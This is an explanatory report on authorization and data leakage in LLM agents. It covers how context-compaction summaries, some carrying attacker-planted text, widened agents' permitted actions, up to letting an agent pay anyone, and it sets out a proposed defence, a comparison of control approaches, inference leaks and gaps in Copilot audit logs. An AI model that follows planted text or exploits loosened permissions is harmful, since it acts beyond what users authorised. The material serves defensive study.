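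In a November study, *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) used a system that reads the user's request, derives a list of permitted actions from it, and blocks everything else. The system relies on the request being in the user's own words. But the researchers recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and the software inserted every one as though the user had written it.

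In Fei and colleagues' main comparison, the range of permitted actions widened in 21 of 30 runs when the system read a summary, in five of 30 when the user restated the request, and in none when the user only asked the agent to continue. Some summaries contained text that an attacker had planted. When the researchers removed that text from 16 summaries, the range still widened in nine, so summarising can loosen restrictions without an attacker's words. In other runs, a summary that dropped a detail sometimes led to permission to pay anyone.

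Setting the limits once at the start would prevent this but make the agent much less useful. In a separate test, agents with fixed limits completed the user's second task in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when the system set new limits for each request.

Fei and colleagues propose giving the agent the summary but giving the permission system the user's exact original messages. Software marks each message as genuine when it arrives and later checks that none is missing, altered or out of order. If the check fails, the agent is not allowed to act. With this protection, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 test runs. The rates may differ in commercial products because the main experiments used small models and a permission system that the researchers had changed to derive new limits for each request. Their remedy still applies to any agent whose limits depend on what the user said.

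### Which acts each approach can control

The seven acts from Halden's table show how the two approaches divide the work.

| Act | Withholding sources before the model reads | Instructing or training the model |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Yes, by keeping files out of search results | Only if an agent chooses its own searches and obeys |
| Open | Yes | Only if an agent chooses its own files and obeys |
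| Process | Yes | No, because the model has already read the text |
| Derive | Only by withholding the whole source | Often, for specific facts |
| Combine | Only for combinations that someone has listed | Not reliably |
| Pass on | Yes, to every recipient the software checks | Sometimes |
| Retain | No, this needs separate rules on storage and deletion | No |

Withholding sources is the better choice wherever it works, and Halden can use it in more cases by preparing separate files, such as one with only the cost and timetable of the complaint. The model's own judgement is then a backup for requests that nobody prepared for.

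Neither approach deals with inference or aggregation from permitted sources. All staff may open the surveyor's calendar entry, the hiring notice and the email about the forklifts, so a filter that checked every recipient's permissions would pass all three. Bhatt and colleagues' guarantee covers the contents of documents but not conclusions a reader could draw from several of them. A model could withhold the conclusion only if it were told that the factory sale was secret, and that instruction would put the secret in its input.

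Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for cases in which agents' messages together revealed something that none had disclosed on its own, and confirmed none in about 179,000 checks. This is somewhat reassuring about their scenarios, but the protected information included details such as account numbers, which nobody can deduce from context, while a factory closure is much easier to guess.

### What logs can add

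Because neither approach catches every inference, Halden also needs a way to review answers afterwards. Copilot's log lists the files behind each answer, so an administrator could search for answers that drew on HR, property and board files together. The company secretary might then find the buyer's question about steel, and could restrict one of the sources before anyone else asked. Logs also help when a filter fails. After the fault in early 2026, for example, a customer would have wanted to know which confidential emails Copilot had used.

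Microsoft's log has gaps that would hinder such an investigation. It omits the text of questions and answers and doesn't identify the user's device. When Copilot in Teams refers to a meeting transcript, the log doesn't record the reference. If transcripts are off, Microsoft doesn't support auditing for Copilot in Teams.

A log that records only who asked is also incomplete when others can read the answer. Halden would need to record who could see each reply when it was posted, since someone may leave the budget channel the next day. If it used several agents, it would also need to log their messages to each other. Ogundoyin and Ikram found far fewer leaks in final answers than in the requests agents sent to other programs and the results they got back, so an auditor who read only the final answers would miss most leaks.
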